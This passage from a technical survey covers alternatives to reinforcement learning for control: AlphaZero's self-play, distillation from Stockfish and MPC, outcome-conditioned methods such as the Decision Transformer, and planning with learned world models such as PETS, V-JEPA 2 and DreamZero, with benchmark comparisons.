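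| c‖θ‖² | Keeps the weights small | None |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, after four hours of training, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate games. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It searched 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match didn't compare them at equal computing power.

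There is a good case for calling this RL, as Silver and colleagues do. AlphaZero learns from games it plays against itself, and its only outside information is the rules, including those that determine who has won. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies expert iteration as approximate policy iteration, a descendant of Bellman's approximation in policy space. In this view, the search improves the policy by looking several moves ahead.

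The argument against classifying AlphaZero as reinforcement learning (RL) is that the policy term in its loss doesn't include the game's outcome, z. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.3, but the search spends 70% of its simulations on it. The update moves the probability towards 0.7 whether AlphaZero wins or loses the game. A policy-gradient method would make the move more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. Anthony and colleagues describe expert iteration both as an RL algorithm and as an extension of imitation learning.

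Over many rounds, though, the game results shape the policy. If a bug scored draws as wins, the value estimate v would rise for drawish positions, the search would favor them, and the network would learn to play for draws. It therefore makes more sense to treat the whole loop as RL when studying badly chosen objectives.

### Chess without search

The chess engine Stockfish can also serve as a fixed teacher. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken 8,864 days without parallel computing. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict which of 128 equal ranges each estimate fell into. To play, the network rates every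 legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without examining any replies.

The largest network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Its teacher was rated 2,713 against programs. The network's two ratings may differ because people resign lost games while programs play on, because programs punish mistakes more severely, or because the two groups' ratings aren't comparable. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorization can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the starting positions were in the training data.

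Predicting the value of every move worked better than cloning Stockfish's best move, solving 83% of puzzles rather than 66% in tests with smaller networks. Much of the advantage came from having more labels, because each position provides about 30 move values, one for each legal move, but only one best move.

The network made occasional tactical mistakes, and it had two unusual weaknesses. It received only the current position, so it couldn't tell when a move would cause a draw by repetition. In overwhelmingly winning positions, many moves fell into the top range, so it sometimes switched between winning plans until the game was drawn or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule for repetitions and let Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them looked winning, so the program still used some search during play.

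The experiment showed that a network can learn much of what a search computes, but search still helps. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, AlphaZero was rated 1,777 using its policy network alone and 2,470 with 400 search simulations per move. The choice of training loss also matters. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that spreading each label over neighbouring ranges closed the puzzle-solving gap between the 270-million-parameter network and AlphaZero with search.

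A fixed teacher also limits how strong the network can become. Ruoss and colleagues consider it unlikely that a network trained this way would significantly outperform its teacher, and they count this as a safety advantage over self-play. Self-play has produced stronger networks. The value network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained by AlphaZero's method, was rated 2,418 without search, compared with 2,299 for the Stockfish-trained network. The difference can't be attributed to the training method alone, because Leela's network also saw the game's history and had a different design. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its policy.

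### Networks in place of MPC

Model predictive control (MPC) is a natural teacher because a small onboard computer may be too slow to solve the MPC optimisation problem at every step. However, a network that copies MPC can make errors that break the limits MPC was designed to enforce. Schoellig and colleagues list two remedies, robustness margins and projection.

A margin treats the network's error as a disturbance. In the running example, if the network's action is always within 0.05 of −0.618x, the errors can shift the position by at most 0.05/0.618 ≈ 0.08 in total. If the position must stay below 1, an MPC teacher designed for a limit of 0.92 leaves enough room. The guarantee fails if the error exceeds 0.05 in any state the system can reach, and testing a sample of states can't rule this out. Projection changes a forbidden action to the nearest permitted one. If the network outputs 0.4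 at x = 0.7, projection reduces it to 0.3. Projection requires a model while the system is running.

MPC can also teach a policy that has cheaper sensors. In *Machine Learning for Robot Planning and Control*, Boots describes a small off-road racing vehicle whose MPC teacher used satellite positioning accurate to a few centimetres, while the network learned to drive from camera images. Boots calls such a teacher a system with more resources during training.

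Liu, You and colleagues (September 2026), in *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control*, trained walking robots with a planner that needs no gradients. The planner tries many variations of an action sequence in a simulator and averages them, giving more weight to the best. It first produces a reference movement, which the policy network clones. The planner then repeatedly searches for better short sequences from states reached in training, and the network imitates those that score well enough. Between searches, the network also trains to track the reference movement, using reward gradients from a differentiable simulator.

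The gradient step uses rewards from the policy's own simulated trials, so the method is partly RL. Liu and colleagues show that, at the network's current parameters, their gradient points in the same direction as the gradient from supervised learning on actions adjusted slightly towards a higher return, so the difference between RL and supervised learning can be small.

For a robot dog trotting with depth images as input, repeated planning raised the return from about 11,000 to 16,000. When the policy had the full state, the gain was modest, and PPO used 196 times as many simulated steps. The researchers then used DAgger to combine several specialist policies into one, which ran on a real Unitree Go2 without further training. The robot crawled under a beam, trotted, and climbed over a box, with no planner running. The method needs differentiable dynamics and a successful reference for each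 task. Its humanoid tests were only in simulation and simplified object handling, for example by tying the carried box to the robot's wrists.

### Teachers trained by reinforcement learning

Robotics groups often train the teacher with RL. As Liu and colleagues describe, the teacher learns in a simulator with privileged information, such as the exact state, and a student then learns to copy the teacher's actions using data from onboard sensors. This avoids running RL directly on images, which takes more computation and memory.

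The student can't reproduce a decision that depends on something it can't sense. If the teacher lifts a leg for a step that the student's camera can't see, the student will at best learn an average response. In a simulated box-carrying task, Liu and colleagues found that a student trained with DAgger performed worse than its teacher throughout the comparison. Guided policy search reduces this problem by adapting the teacher to the student, which a fixed RL teacher doesn't do.

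The student trains without a reward, so that stage is an alternative to RL. But its behaviour still comes from a teacher that was trained to maximise a reward. If the teacher learned to exploit a fault in that reward, the student can copy the exploit.

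## Predicting actions from a desired outcome, 2019 to 2026

Cloning copies whatever the recordings contain, so a mixture of good, mediocre and failed runs yields a mediocre policy. Outcome conditioning labels each action with the result that followed, and the user then asks for a good result, so it can learn from all of these runs without imitating the failures. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) explains that mediocre data are useful because an action that led to a mediocre return is a correct example of how to get one.

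In the running example, suppose three recorded runs start from x = 1 and use gains of 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Their first actions are −0.3, −0.6 and −1, and their total costs are 2.14, 1.62 and 2. If the user asks for a cost of 1.62, a network fitted to these runs outputs about −0.6, close to the optimal −0.618. If the user asks for 1.5, which no policy can achieve, the output depends on how the network extrapolates.

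Training maximises Σ log π(u|x, ω), where the outcome ω can be a return or a state to reach.

### Upside-down RL and learned goals

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed training a network to act on commands such as "get so much reward within so much time". The name refers to the return, or total reward, which value-based RL predicts and this method takes as an input. Any stretch of a recording can serve as a training example, because its first action helped to fulfil the command given by its length and total reward. A run of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches.

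Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a working algorithm:

1. Record some runs with random actions.
2. Train the network on the best runs so far.
3. Choose a new command. The time allowed is the average length of the best runs, and the desired return lies between their average return and one standard deviation above it.
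4. Run the policy with this command, add the new runs to the data, and go back to step 2.

On a simulated spacecraft landing, upside-down RL performed about as well as deep Q-learning but worse than an actor-critic method. It beat both on a game based on *Doom*, but was much slower than the RL methods at learning to balance a double pendulum. When the researchers withheld all reward until the end of each run, the RL methods became unstable or very slow, or failed completely, while upside-down RL kept much of its performance. One trained lander also produced lower returns when given lower targets, with a correlation of about 0.98 between the returns requested and obtained.

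This loop uses supervised training, but it is close to RL under the working rule because it selects among the policy's own trials by their rewards. A version that learns only from a fixed set of recordings of other policies is more clearly an alternative to RL.

Goal-conditioned supervised learning needs no reward. It treats each state that a run reached as if it had been the goal. If a robot arm aims for a cup but ends up at a door handle, the recording is a correct example of how to reach the handle. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) applies this repeatedly to the policy's own attempts, without demonstrations or a value function. The method's main weakness is exploration, which relies mostly on randomness in the policy. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning with Sub-Goal Prediction* (2023) notes that the method also trains more often on nearby goals than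 on distant ones.

### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to fixed datasets using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network reads a run as the sequence

R̂₁, x₁, u₁, R̂₂, x₂, u₂, …

where R̂ₜ, the return-to-go, is the sum of the rewards from step t to the end. A run with rewards of 3, 0 and 7 has returns-to-go of 10, 7 and 7. At each step the network predicts the action from the current return-to-go and state and a limited number of earlier steps. The loss is the squared error for continuous actions and −log π(u) for discrete ones.

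To run the network, the user supplies the first return-to-go as a target. After each action, the program subtracts the reward received, so a target of 10 becomes 7 after a reward of 3. Offline RL methods estimate which action is best, so they can choose an action because its value is overestimated. The network never makes this estimate, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why their method works without the safeguards that offline RL needs.

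The main comparison for the Decision Transformer was with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline RL method that deliberately keeps its value estimates low. On Atari games, where 100 is a professional player's score, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 on Breakout against 211.1 for CQL, but only 15.4 on Qbert against 104.2. The methods scored similarly on the other two games, Pong and Seaquest. On nine datasets from simulated walking robots, where 100 is an expert's score, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9.

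The Decision Transformer's advantage over CQL was much larger on a task with a long delay. The player passes through three rooms and can open a door in the third only after picking up a key in the first. After training on 10,000 random runs, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. But cloning only the successful runs achieved 95.1%, so the task didn't need a return input or a special network.

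### How much the transformer matters

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS* ("RL via supervised learning"), replaced the transformer with a plain network with two hidden layers, whose only inputs are the current state and the desired outcome. They also reran CQL, because Chen and colleagues had taken its walking scores from an older paper that used a faulty version of the data. The table gives averages over three simulated robots. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as an expert, "medium-replay" data from everything an RL agent did while reaching that level, and "medium-expert" data from an equal mixture of medium and expert runs.

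| Data | Cloning all runs | Cloning the best 10% | Decision Transformer | RvS | CQL, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 56.9 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| Medium-replay | 26.9 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 57.4 | 77.1 |
| Medium-expert | 71.7 | 104.3 | 100.8 | 100.0 | 99.1 |

On the corrected data, CQL averages 80.6 over the nine datasets, ahead of the Decision Transformer's 74.7. The simple network comes within a few points of the transformer if it is large enough and its regularisation (measures against overfitting) is tuned. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the conditioning matters more than the transformer. Cloning the best 10% of runs also does about as well on these datasets, so much of the gain over plain cloning may come from imitating the better runs. With less data, discarding runs hurts performance. On Breakout, cloning the best 10% scored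 28.5, about a tenth of the Decision Transformer's score.

The choice of outcome can matter more than the choice of network. In a set of mazes where a four-legged robot earns a reward only for reaching the goal, the Decision Transformer averaged 19.8. RvS averaged 25.6 when given a desired return and 53.5 when given the goal's location, the latter slightly above the best published CQL average of 50.6. Supplying the location assumes that the user knows what earns the reward, whereas the other methods had to learn this from the data.

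Setting a target return doesn't reliably produce that return. On one walking dataset, a target of 100 produced about 70 and a target of 110 produced about 105, because the network could only imitate one or the other of the two policies in the data. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target for each task, which requires trials that aren't available in a truly offline setting. A common approach, according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), is to set the target above the highest return theoretically possible and rely on the network to extrapolate.

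### Luck mistaken for skill

Suppose that action A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while action B always gives 5. The data contain 1,000 trials, half with each action. About 50 trials gave a reward of 10, and all of them used A. A network that has learned the data perfectly therefore picks A whenever the user asks for 10. Its average reward is then 1, compared with 3 for choosing at random and 5 for always choosing B.

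The network correctly predicts which action preceded a reward of 10, but the user wanted to know which action would earn the most. The two answers are the same only if the result depends on the action alone. Selecting the trials that yielded 10 removes the 450 in which A yielded nothing, so A appears to succeed every time. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, stress that more data or a larger network can't correct this.

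Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the learned policy from Bayes' rule. If β is the policy that produced the data and g is the requested return, then

π(u|x, g) = β(u|x) · P(g|x, u) / P(g|x).

The policy makes an action more likely if it led to exactly g more often than average, but it remains biased towards the actions β took most often. In the gamble, a request for 5 would have given the right answer, but sometimes no request does. Suppose A returns 1 with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, both return 0 otherwise, and A makes up only 10% of the data. A and B then appear equally often among the trials that return 1 (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). A request for 1 therefore selects each with probability 0.5, for an average return of 0.5, compared with 0.9 for always choosing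 A. A request for 0, the only other return in the data, does far worse.

Early benchmarks largely hid this problem because Atari games and simulated robots are nearly deterministic. Driving and conversation are less predictable because other people's behaviour affects the result.

### Joining parts of different runs

Even without randomness, the method can fail to combine the good parts of two runs. Suppose some runs go from the start to a junction and then turn into a dead end, for a return of 0. Others begin elsewhere, pass through the same junction and reach the goal, for a return of 1. The best route from the start goes through the junction to the goal, but no run contains all of it.

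Dynamic programming finds this route. The second group of runs shows that the junction is worth 1, so an action that leads there from the start is also worth 1. Outcome conditioning labels that action with the return of its own run, which is 0. No run from the start has a return of 1, so a request for 1 there has no defined answer. A network that also receives earlier steps as input can do worse, because every run in its data that went from the start to the junction continued to the dead end. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments, RvS reached the goal by following the most common action until it met the successful runs, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added runs that led away from the junction, RvS failed too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this problem, known as trajectory stitching, the central limitation of Decision Transformers.

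### When the method provably works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the policy achieves nearly the return requested under three conditions:

- From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded runs achieved exactly the target return.
- At every step, the reward and next state differ from their usual values with a probability of at most ε.
- The target falls by the reward received after each step, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

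For runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the target by at most ε(1/α + 2)H². With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and H = 10, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With H = 100, the bound is 120, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is 100. If ε = 0, the policy achieves the target exactly, so it is optimal when the target is the best achievable return. The user has to know that return in advance.

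This result assumes unlimited data, and meeting the first condition can take an enormous amount. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic problem with four states in which outcome conditioning needs around 10^(H/2) runs, where H is the number of steps, to beat the policy that produced the data. For 20 steps, that is 10 billion runs. It needs so many because it relies on whole runs that went well, whereas dynamic programming needs only examples of the individual steps.

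The Decision Transformer did best in experiments with a small amount of good data. Given 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen, it beat the offline RL methods, but they caught up when given 5,000 expert demonstrations.

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the theory to methods that keep collecting their own data. It proves that the policies and their values change continuously as randomness enters a deterministic problem. This is compatible with the failures above because, in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples of large losses under slight randomness, the requested return also becomes rarer as the randomness shrinks.

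### Removing luck from the labels

Paster and colleagues' fix, ESPER, labels each run with the average return of similar runs instead of its own return. In the gamble, every trial of A gets the label 1 and every trial of B gets 5. When the user asks for 5, the highest label, the network picks B.

ESPER groups the runs by training two networks against each other. One assigns each run to a group, and the other predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the group. The grouping network learns to choose groups that don't improve this prediction, because a group that did would have to contain information about luck. It also learns to choose groups that help predict the actions, which stops it from putting every run in one group.

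On a simplified version of the puzzle game *2048*, ESPER won 81% of games, CQL 70% and the Decision Transformer 57%. Against a Connect Four opponent that plays partly at random, ESPER scored 0.99 out of 1 and CQL 0.61. ESPER can fail if the next state is too hard to predict, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings. Schmidhuber had already suggested using expected rewards as commands in random environments, and acknowledged that this borrows central parts of dynamic programming. Outcome conditioning had originally appealed to researchers partly because it avoided value estimates.

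Other fixes use value estimates more directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* covers a variant called QDT, which relabels the data with values from Q-learning because Q-learning can carry information from one run to another. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) uses Q-values to align the network's behaviour with the requested return.

### Recent work

Researchers have also widened the range of outcomes and instructions that policies can condition on. *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists versions that use future states, example runs or a learned description of the task. The robot model π0.7 trains on demonstrations with quality labels.

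The simplest form of outcome conditioning is to imitate only the runs that succeeded. Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that doing this exactly never lowers the probability of success. The relative gain in each state is at least (s/m)², where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the chance of success across the old policy's actions. When the method fails, it does so by hardly changing the policy. For example, if two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitating the successes raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%.

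In the gamble, if success means a payment of 10, imitating the successes doubles the probability of success from 5% to 10%, consistent with the theorem, but lowers the average payment from 3 to 1. Russo warns that defining success as a return above some threshold can speed up improvement but may optimize the wrong objective. The theory also covers language models fine-tuned on their own successful answers. Adding a token changes the text deterministically, so success doesn't depend on luck in the environment.

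Zhou and Levine report in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) that plain outcome conditioning still typically does worse than dedicated RL methods. They studied networks that condition on the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. On 20 simulated tasks, this input had little effect on the networks' actions. Changing the requested advantage from low to high altered the action less than half as much as changing the random noise from which the network generates the action. Srivastava and colleagues had a similar problem in 2019, when simply appending the command to the other inputs gave very inconsistent results.

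Zhou and Levine's remedy is to train one network without the advantage input, then a second that learns only the correction for each advantage. To choose an action, the policy starts from the first network's distribution and shifts it towards actions typical of a high advantage and away from those typical of a low one. This favours the best actions rather than those that match a specified advantage. The method outperformed earlier RL methods on 26 long tasks with rare rewards. The policy is trained by supervised learning, but its labels come from a learned value function and it seeks the actions with the highest estimates. By the reasoning that classes offline Q-learning as RL, this method is closer to RL than the Decision Transformer is.

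## Planning with learned models of the world, 2018 to 2026

Model predictive control (MPC) needs a dynamics model, but for many systems nobody can write down the equations, such as those predicting what a robot's camera will show after the gripper closes on a crumpled bag. A neural network f with parameters θ can instead learn a model from recorded triples of state x, action u and next state x′, by minimising the sum of ‖f(x, u; θ) − x′‖² over the recordings. A planner then uses f in place of the equations.

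The recordings don't need rewards, and failed attempts illustrate the dynamics as well as successful ones. The same model can serve many tasks because only the cost function changes. The planner can also join parts of different runs into a sequence that no recording contains, which outcome conditioning often fails to do.

### Sampling planners

Iterative LQR improves a plan using derivatives of the model. Doing the same with a neural network model often leads to poor plans. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared two planners on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. Gradient descent through the learned model solved 28% of cases, while a planner that only ran the model forward on sampled actions solved 86%.

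That planner used the cross-entropy method (CEM):

1. Draw N random sequences of T actions from a normal distribution.
2. Use the model to predict where each sequence leads, and calculate its cost.
3. Keep the K cheapest sequences, and set the distribution's mean and spread to match them.
4. Repeat from step 1 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Carry out the first action or first few actions, observe the new state and plan again.

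Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) computes its new plan as a weighted average of all the sampled action sequences, instead of discarding most of them. A sequence with cost C gets weight exp(−C/λ), so a small λ puts nearly all the weight on the best sequence and a large λ weights all sequences almost equally.

In the running example, suppose the position is 1 and the planner looks one step ahead with a terminal cost of 1.618x², so the best action is −0.618. If the planner draws the actions −1.2, −0.8, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.9, their costs, u² + 1.618(1 + u)², are 1.50, 0.70, 0.88, 2.37 and 6.65. CEM with K = 2 keeps −0.8 and −0.3 and draws its next samples around their mean, −0.55. MPPI with λ = 0.5 moves to −0.64 in one round.

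Both methods resemble the random search over policies described earlier, but they search over actions for the current state, and a bad candidate wastes some computation instead of causing a failed run.

### PETS

Early neural-network models worked poorly for planning because they overfitted when data were scarce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) addressed this problem with PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which handles two kinds of uncertainty separately.

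Some uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself. Each network therefore outputs a mean μ and a covariance Σ for the next state, and training minimises

(μ − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − x′) + log det Σ.

A large Σ reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction but increases the second term, so the loss is lowest when Σ matches the spread in the data.

Other uncertainty comes from having too little data. PETS trains five networks, each on its own random resample of the recordings. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere.

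PETS starts with one run of random actions, then alternates between training the networks and running the system. At every step, it uses CEM to search for the best action sequence. To score a sequence, it simulates 20 copies of the current state, called particles. Each particle follows one of the networks and draws its next state at random from that network's prediction. The score is the total reward averaged over the particles.

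On four simulated tasks, PETS matched the final performance of the RL method PPO in fewer than 100 trials. On the half-cheetah, a running robot, it needed 8 times fewer samples than soft actor-critic and 125 times fewer than PPO. Removing either kind of uncertainty hurt performance on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, and a single network without uncertainty did worst. The way particles moved between networks affected performance much less.

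PETS had an advantage in the comparison because its planner had the reward formula and could calculate the reward for any imagined state, whereas the RL methods only observed rewards as they occurred. PETS also performed less well in later tests. In *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it converged slowly, and a modified version earned nearly four times the original's average return on the two-legged Walker2d.

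PETS is an alternative to reinforcement learning under the working rule because it uses its trials to train only the dynamics model, although Chua and colleagues call it a reinforcement learning algorithm.

### How planning magnifies model error

Suppose an action in the running example moves the position by u, but the learned model predicts a change of bu. A planner that tries to reach zero in one step chooses u = −x/b, so each step multiplies the true position by 1 − 1/b. With b = 2, the actions are too small and the position halves at each step. With b = 0.4, they are too large, and the position changes sign and grows in magnitude by half at each step. The position settles at zero only if b is greater than 0.5.

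Penalising effort makes the planner less sensitive to errors in its model. With the original cost function, x² + u², and an unlimited horizon, a model with b = 0.4 gives a gain of 0.82, and each step reduces the true distance to 18% of its previous value.

In larger problems, the planner's search makes the model's errors more harmful. It picks the sequence with the best predicted result, and a plan can score well because it is good or because the model overestimates it. If 1,000 candidate plans are all worth exactly 0, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the winning plan will have a predicted value of about 3.2 on average, compared with about 1.5 for 10 candidates. A more thorough search can therefore widen the gap between predicted and actual results. The errors also tend to be largest far from the training data, and an unrestricted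 search will find plans that lead there.

An ensemble reduces this problem because a plan has to score well under several models. Averaging five independent errors cuts the inflated value from 3.2 to about 1.4. In the running example, suppose the ensemble has two models, with b = 0.4 and b = 2. Starting from x = 1, the action that minimises the average squared distance from zero is −0.58, which leaves x at 0.42. Planning with the first model alone leaves x at −1.5, and planning with the second alone leaves it at 0.5. A designer can also subtract a penalty where the models disagree, although PETS only averages. Neither method corrects an error that all the models share.

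The other remedy is to collect new data. When PETS acts on a false prediction, it adds the real outcome to its training set, which corrects the model. A model trained once on a fixed set of recordings can't be corrected this way, so its designers often restrict the planner to actions like those in the data.

### Planning from camera images

For planning from camera images, latent world models predict a compact numerical description of each future image instead of its pixels, most of which have nothing to do with the task. Zhou and colleagues used DINOv2, an existing image network, to turn each image into a grid of features, and trained a second network to predict the next grid from recent grids and actions. The user specifies the task with a picture of the goal. The cross-entropy method (CEM) then searches for actions whose predicted features end up close to those of the goal picture, so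 the method needs neither a reward function nor expert demonstrations.

In simulation, the system succeeded in 90% of block-pushing cases and 98% of maze cases. The maze figure fell to 80% when the system carried out its whole plan without re-planning from new observations. The results depended heavily on the training data. In a separate block-pushing test, training on 200 recorded runs gave a success rate of 8%, and training on 18,500 gave 92%. Success fell to 34% in a version with shapes missing from the training data. Finding one plan took 53 seconds.

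*V-JEPA 2* (2025) brought this approach to real robot arms. Its image encoder had learned from internet video with no recorded actions, over a million hours according to *RoboJEPA* (2026). The researchers froze the encoder and trained V-JEPA 2-AC, a predictor with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a Franka arm, including failed attempts. Each action is a change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The researchers tested V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories that don't appear in the data. They compared it with Octo, a robot policy that they fine-tuned by behaviour cloning, using later images from each run as goals. The table shows average success over 20 trials per task.

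| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action. Planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took 4 minutes per action even with a tenth as many samples, and never completed a pick-and-place task.

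The pick-and-place results depended on images of two intermediate stages, which the researchers supplied along with the goal image. In the timing comparison, the planner planned only one action ahead, so the intermediate images provided much of the sequence that a longer plan would have. Planning further ahead is difficult because prediction errors accumulate with each step. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, and limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the data.

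V-JEPA 2-AC also has no equivalent of PETS's ensemble to show when its predictions are unreliable. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a version of V-JEPA 2-AC's design that predicts a range of possible futures, but so far only theory and toy experiments support it. *RoboJEPA* keeps V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder and planner but trains the predictor on a much larger mixture of robot demonstrations.

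### Training a policy inside the model

Dreamer, a series of algorithms by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also learns a world model, but doesn't plan with it at run time. It generates imagined runs and trains an actor-critic policy on the rewards the model predicts for them. This is RL, because the policy still learns from trials, which take place in the learned model. The finished policy acts quickly because the computation took place during training.

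The same world model can be used for planning or for training a policy by RL. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained DreamerV3's model without rewards and used it for planning. It solved every maze case but only 30% of block-pushing cases. Planners and policies trained by RL can both exploit a model's errors. Correcting the model immediately changes a planner's behaviour, but the effects of the errors remain in a trained policy's weights.

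### LeCun's case for planning over RL

The best-known advocate of planning over RL is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, complains that RL "requires insane amounts of trials". In a post that Gold reproduces in *MPC Outshines RL in Trials*, LeCun says that MPC needs no trials for a new task, given a good world model and a good objective. LeCun (2022) adds that animals with good world models can avoid dangerous mistakes in unfamiliar situations, which trial and error can't guarantee. A listener's notes, *Objective-Driven AI*, record the advice to use RL only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome, to adjust the world model or the critic that estimates future costs.

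LeCun's company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to develop world models, according to the Financial Express article *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

One reply is that "given a good world model" assumes away most of the difficulty. The block-pushing model needed thousands of runs to become useful for a single simulated puzzle, and its planner still failed on most new shapes. Another reply is that planning can be too slow. A robot that plans for 16 seconds before each movement can't catch a falling cup, while a trained policy can respond in a fraction of a second. Chua and colleagues themselves suggested training a policy to avoid the computation that planning requires, and LeCun's own proposal includes a reactive mode as well as a planning mode.

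Dreamer is the most direct counterexample to LeCun's argument for planning over RL, because it needs fewer real trials by learning a model and still uses RL. The saving is therefore better evidence for learned models than for planning. A fast simulator can also run many trials quickly, and RL without a learned dynamics model has reached top human level at StarCraft II and Dota 2. LeCun's argument is most convincing for physical robots that face many different goals and don't need to act quickly.

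LeCun (2026) also rejects models that generate video, arguing that they have to predict every detail and that those built on tokens don't work for continuous, noisy data. The Cosmos planner was slow and unsuccessful in 2025, which seemed to support this, but video-based robot policies did much better in 2026.

### Models that predict video and actions together

Most large robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a network pretrained on images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the objection that such a network learns about physics only from the robot actions in its later training. World-action models instead start from a video generator and learn to predict future images and robot actions together.

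Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built DreamZero at Nvidia from a video model with 14 billion parameters. Its prediction amounts to a product of two parts:

P(video, actions | past) = P(video | past) × P(actions | past, video).

The first factor is a forecast of video showing the robot successfully following the instruction. The second is inverse dynamics, the actions that would produce that video. One network learns both by removing noise from recorded video and actions. The robot data were about 500 hours of people remotely operating an AgiBot robot in 22 places, such as homes and shops, with few repeated tasks.

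After each short burst of actions, DreamZero replaces its predicted images with real ones, so errors in the video don't build up over a run. A straightforward implementation took 5.7 seconds to predict each burst. Faster hardware, reuse of earlier calculations and fewer noise-removal steps cut this to 0.15 seconds.

*Cosmos Policy* (2026) applies a similar idea to a video model with 2 billion parameters, and *ARC* includes a test of a newer model from the Cosmos family. The table compares these models with the best VLA in each test. The DreamZero figures include partial credit for unfinished tasks, and the others are success rates.

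| Test | Video-and-action model | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks in new places | DreamZero, 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, new tasks | DreamZero, 39.5% | 16.3% |
| LIBERO (simulated) | Cosmos Policy, 98.5% | 97.4% |
| RoboCasa (simulated) | Cosmos Policy, 67.1% | 66.4% |
| RoboLab-120 | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, 36.8% | 28.0% |

The advantage is largest for new places and new movements, such as untying shoelaces. It nearly disappears on LIBERO, where most methods already score above 90%. Cosmos Policy and the VLA scored similarly on RoboCasa, but Cosmos Policy used 50 demonstrations per task and the VLA used 300, which suggests that video pretraining reduces the robot data needed. After further training on specific tasks, DreamZero was clearly better at packing fruit but about equal at folding shirts and clearing tables. Better training can also narrow the gap. When *ARC* fine-tuned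 both of its models on written explanations of each action, they reached 48.8% and 45.3%.

Ye and colleagues matched the number and size of training updates across methods, but each of DreamZero's updates takes a lot of computation because the model has 14 billion parameters. Most of its failures began when it generated a wrong video, which the robot then followed accurately. That makes failures easier to diagnose and suggests that better video models would directly improve the policy.

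Unlike PETS, DreamZero generates one future and acts on it, without comparing alternatives or scoring them, so it is behaviour cloning with video as an extra prediction target. In its basic mode, Cosmos Policy discards the predicted images and uses only the actions. Training it without the extra targets lowered its LIBERO score by 1.5 percentage points, while starting from random weights instead of the video model's lowered it by 3.9.

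Cosmos Policy can also plan by proposing several action sequences, predicting the images that would follow each, estimating the chance of success from those images, and carrying out the most promising sequence. Demonstrations alone were not enough to train it to do this, because they rarely show failure. The base model could predict a firm grip on a bag's slider when the real gripper was about to lose it. The researchers fine-tuned a second copy on 648 recorded robot trials, with successes and failures labelled. Planning with this copy raised the average score on two difficult tasks by 12.5 points, but each decision took about five seconds.

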